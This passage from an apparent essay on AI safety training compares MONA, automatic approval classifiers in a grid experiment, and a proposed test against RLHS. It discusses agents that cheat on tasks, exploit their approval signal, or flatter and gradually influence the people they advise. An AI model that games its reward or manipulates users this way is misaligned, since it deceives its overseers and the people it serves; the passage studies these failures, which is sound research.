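Developers could also use real outcomes to teach raters without including those outcomes in the reward. A contractor who has studied fifty failed cafés can make better forecasts, and an agent trained on those forecasts still earns approval only for plans the contractor understands. That limit would disappear if developers replaced the contractor with a statistical model of which responses preceded good outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that a developer derives automatically from results, because it can reward a pattern that nobody understands. A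 surrogate index used as a reward would have this problem.

Any large-scale use of MONA would still need automatic approval, since people can't judge every step. Heath made a first attempt at this in the grid experiment, training one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, then using the difference between their outputs as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

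Heath warns that an agent has little opportunity to cheat if it fails at almost everything. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to cheat, and we can't tell which from his results.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes MONA among its methods for limiting how hard a system optimises. It says most of these methods haven't been tested in frontier AI systems and calls MONA a notable exception. But the evidence it cites is the original MONA paper, in which the language models worked on tasks of only two steps. It also acknowledges that short-sighted training reduces performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit the approval used to reward it.

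Neither team compared MONA with RLHS on the same task. A fair comparison would need an assistant that advises people over many turns and could both flatter them in one reply and influence them gradually. Human raters would forecast the consequences for one group of assistants and see simulated outcomes for another. The researchers would judge both groups by a measure that neither was trained on, such as whether people's decisions met needs they had written down before the first conversation.
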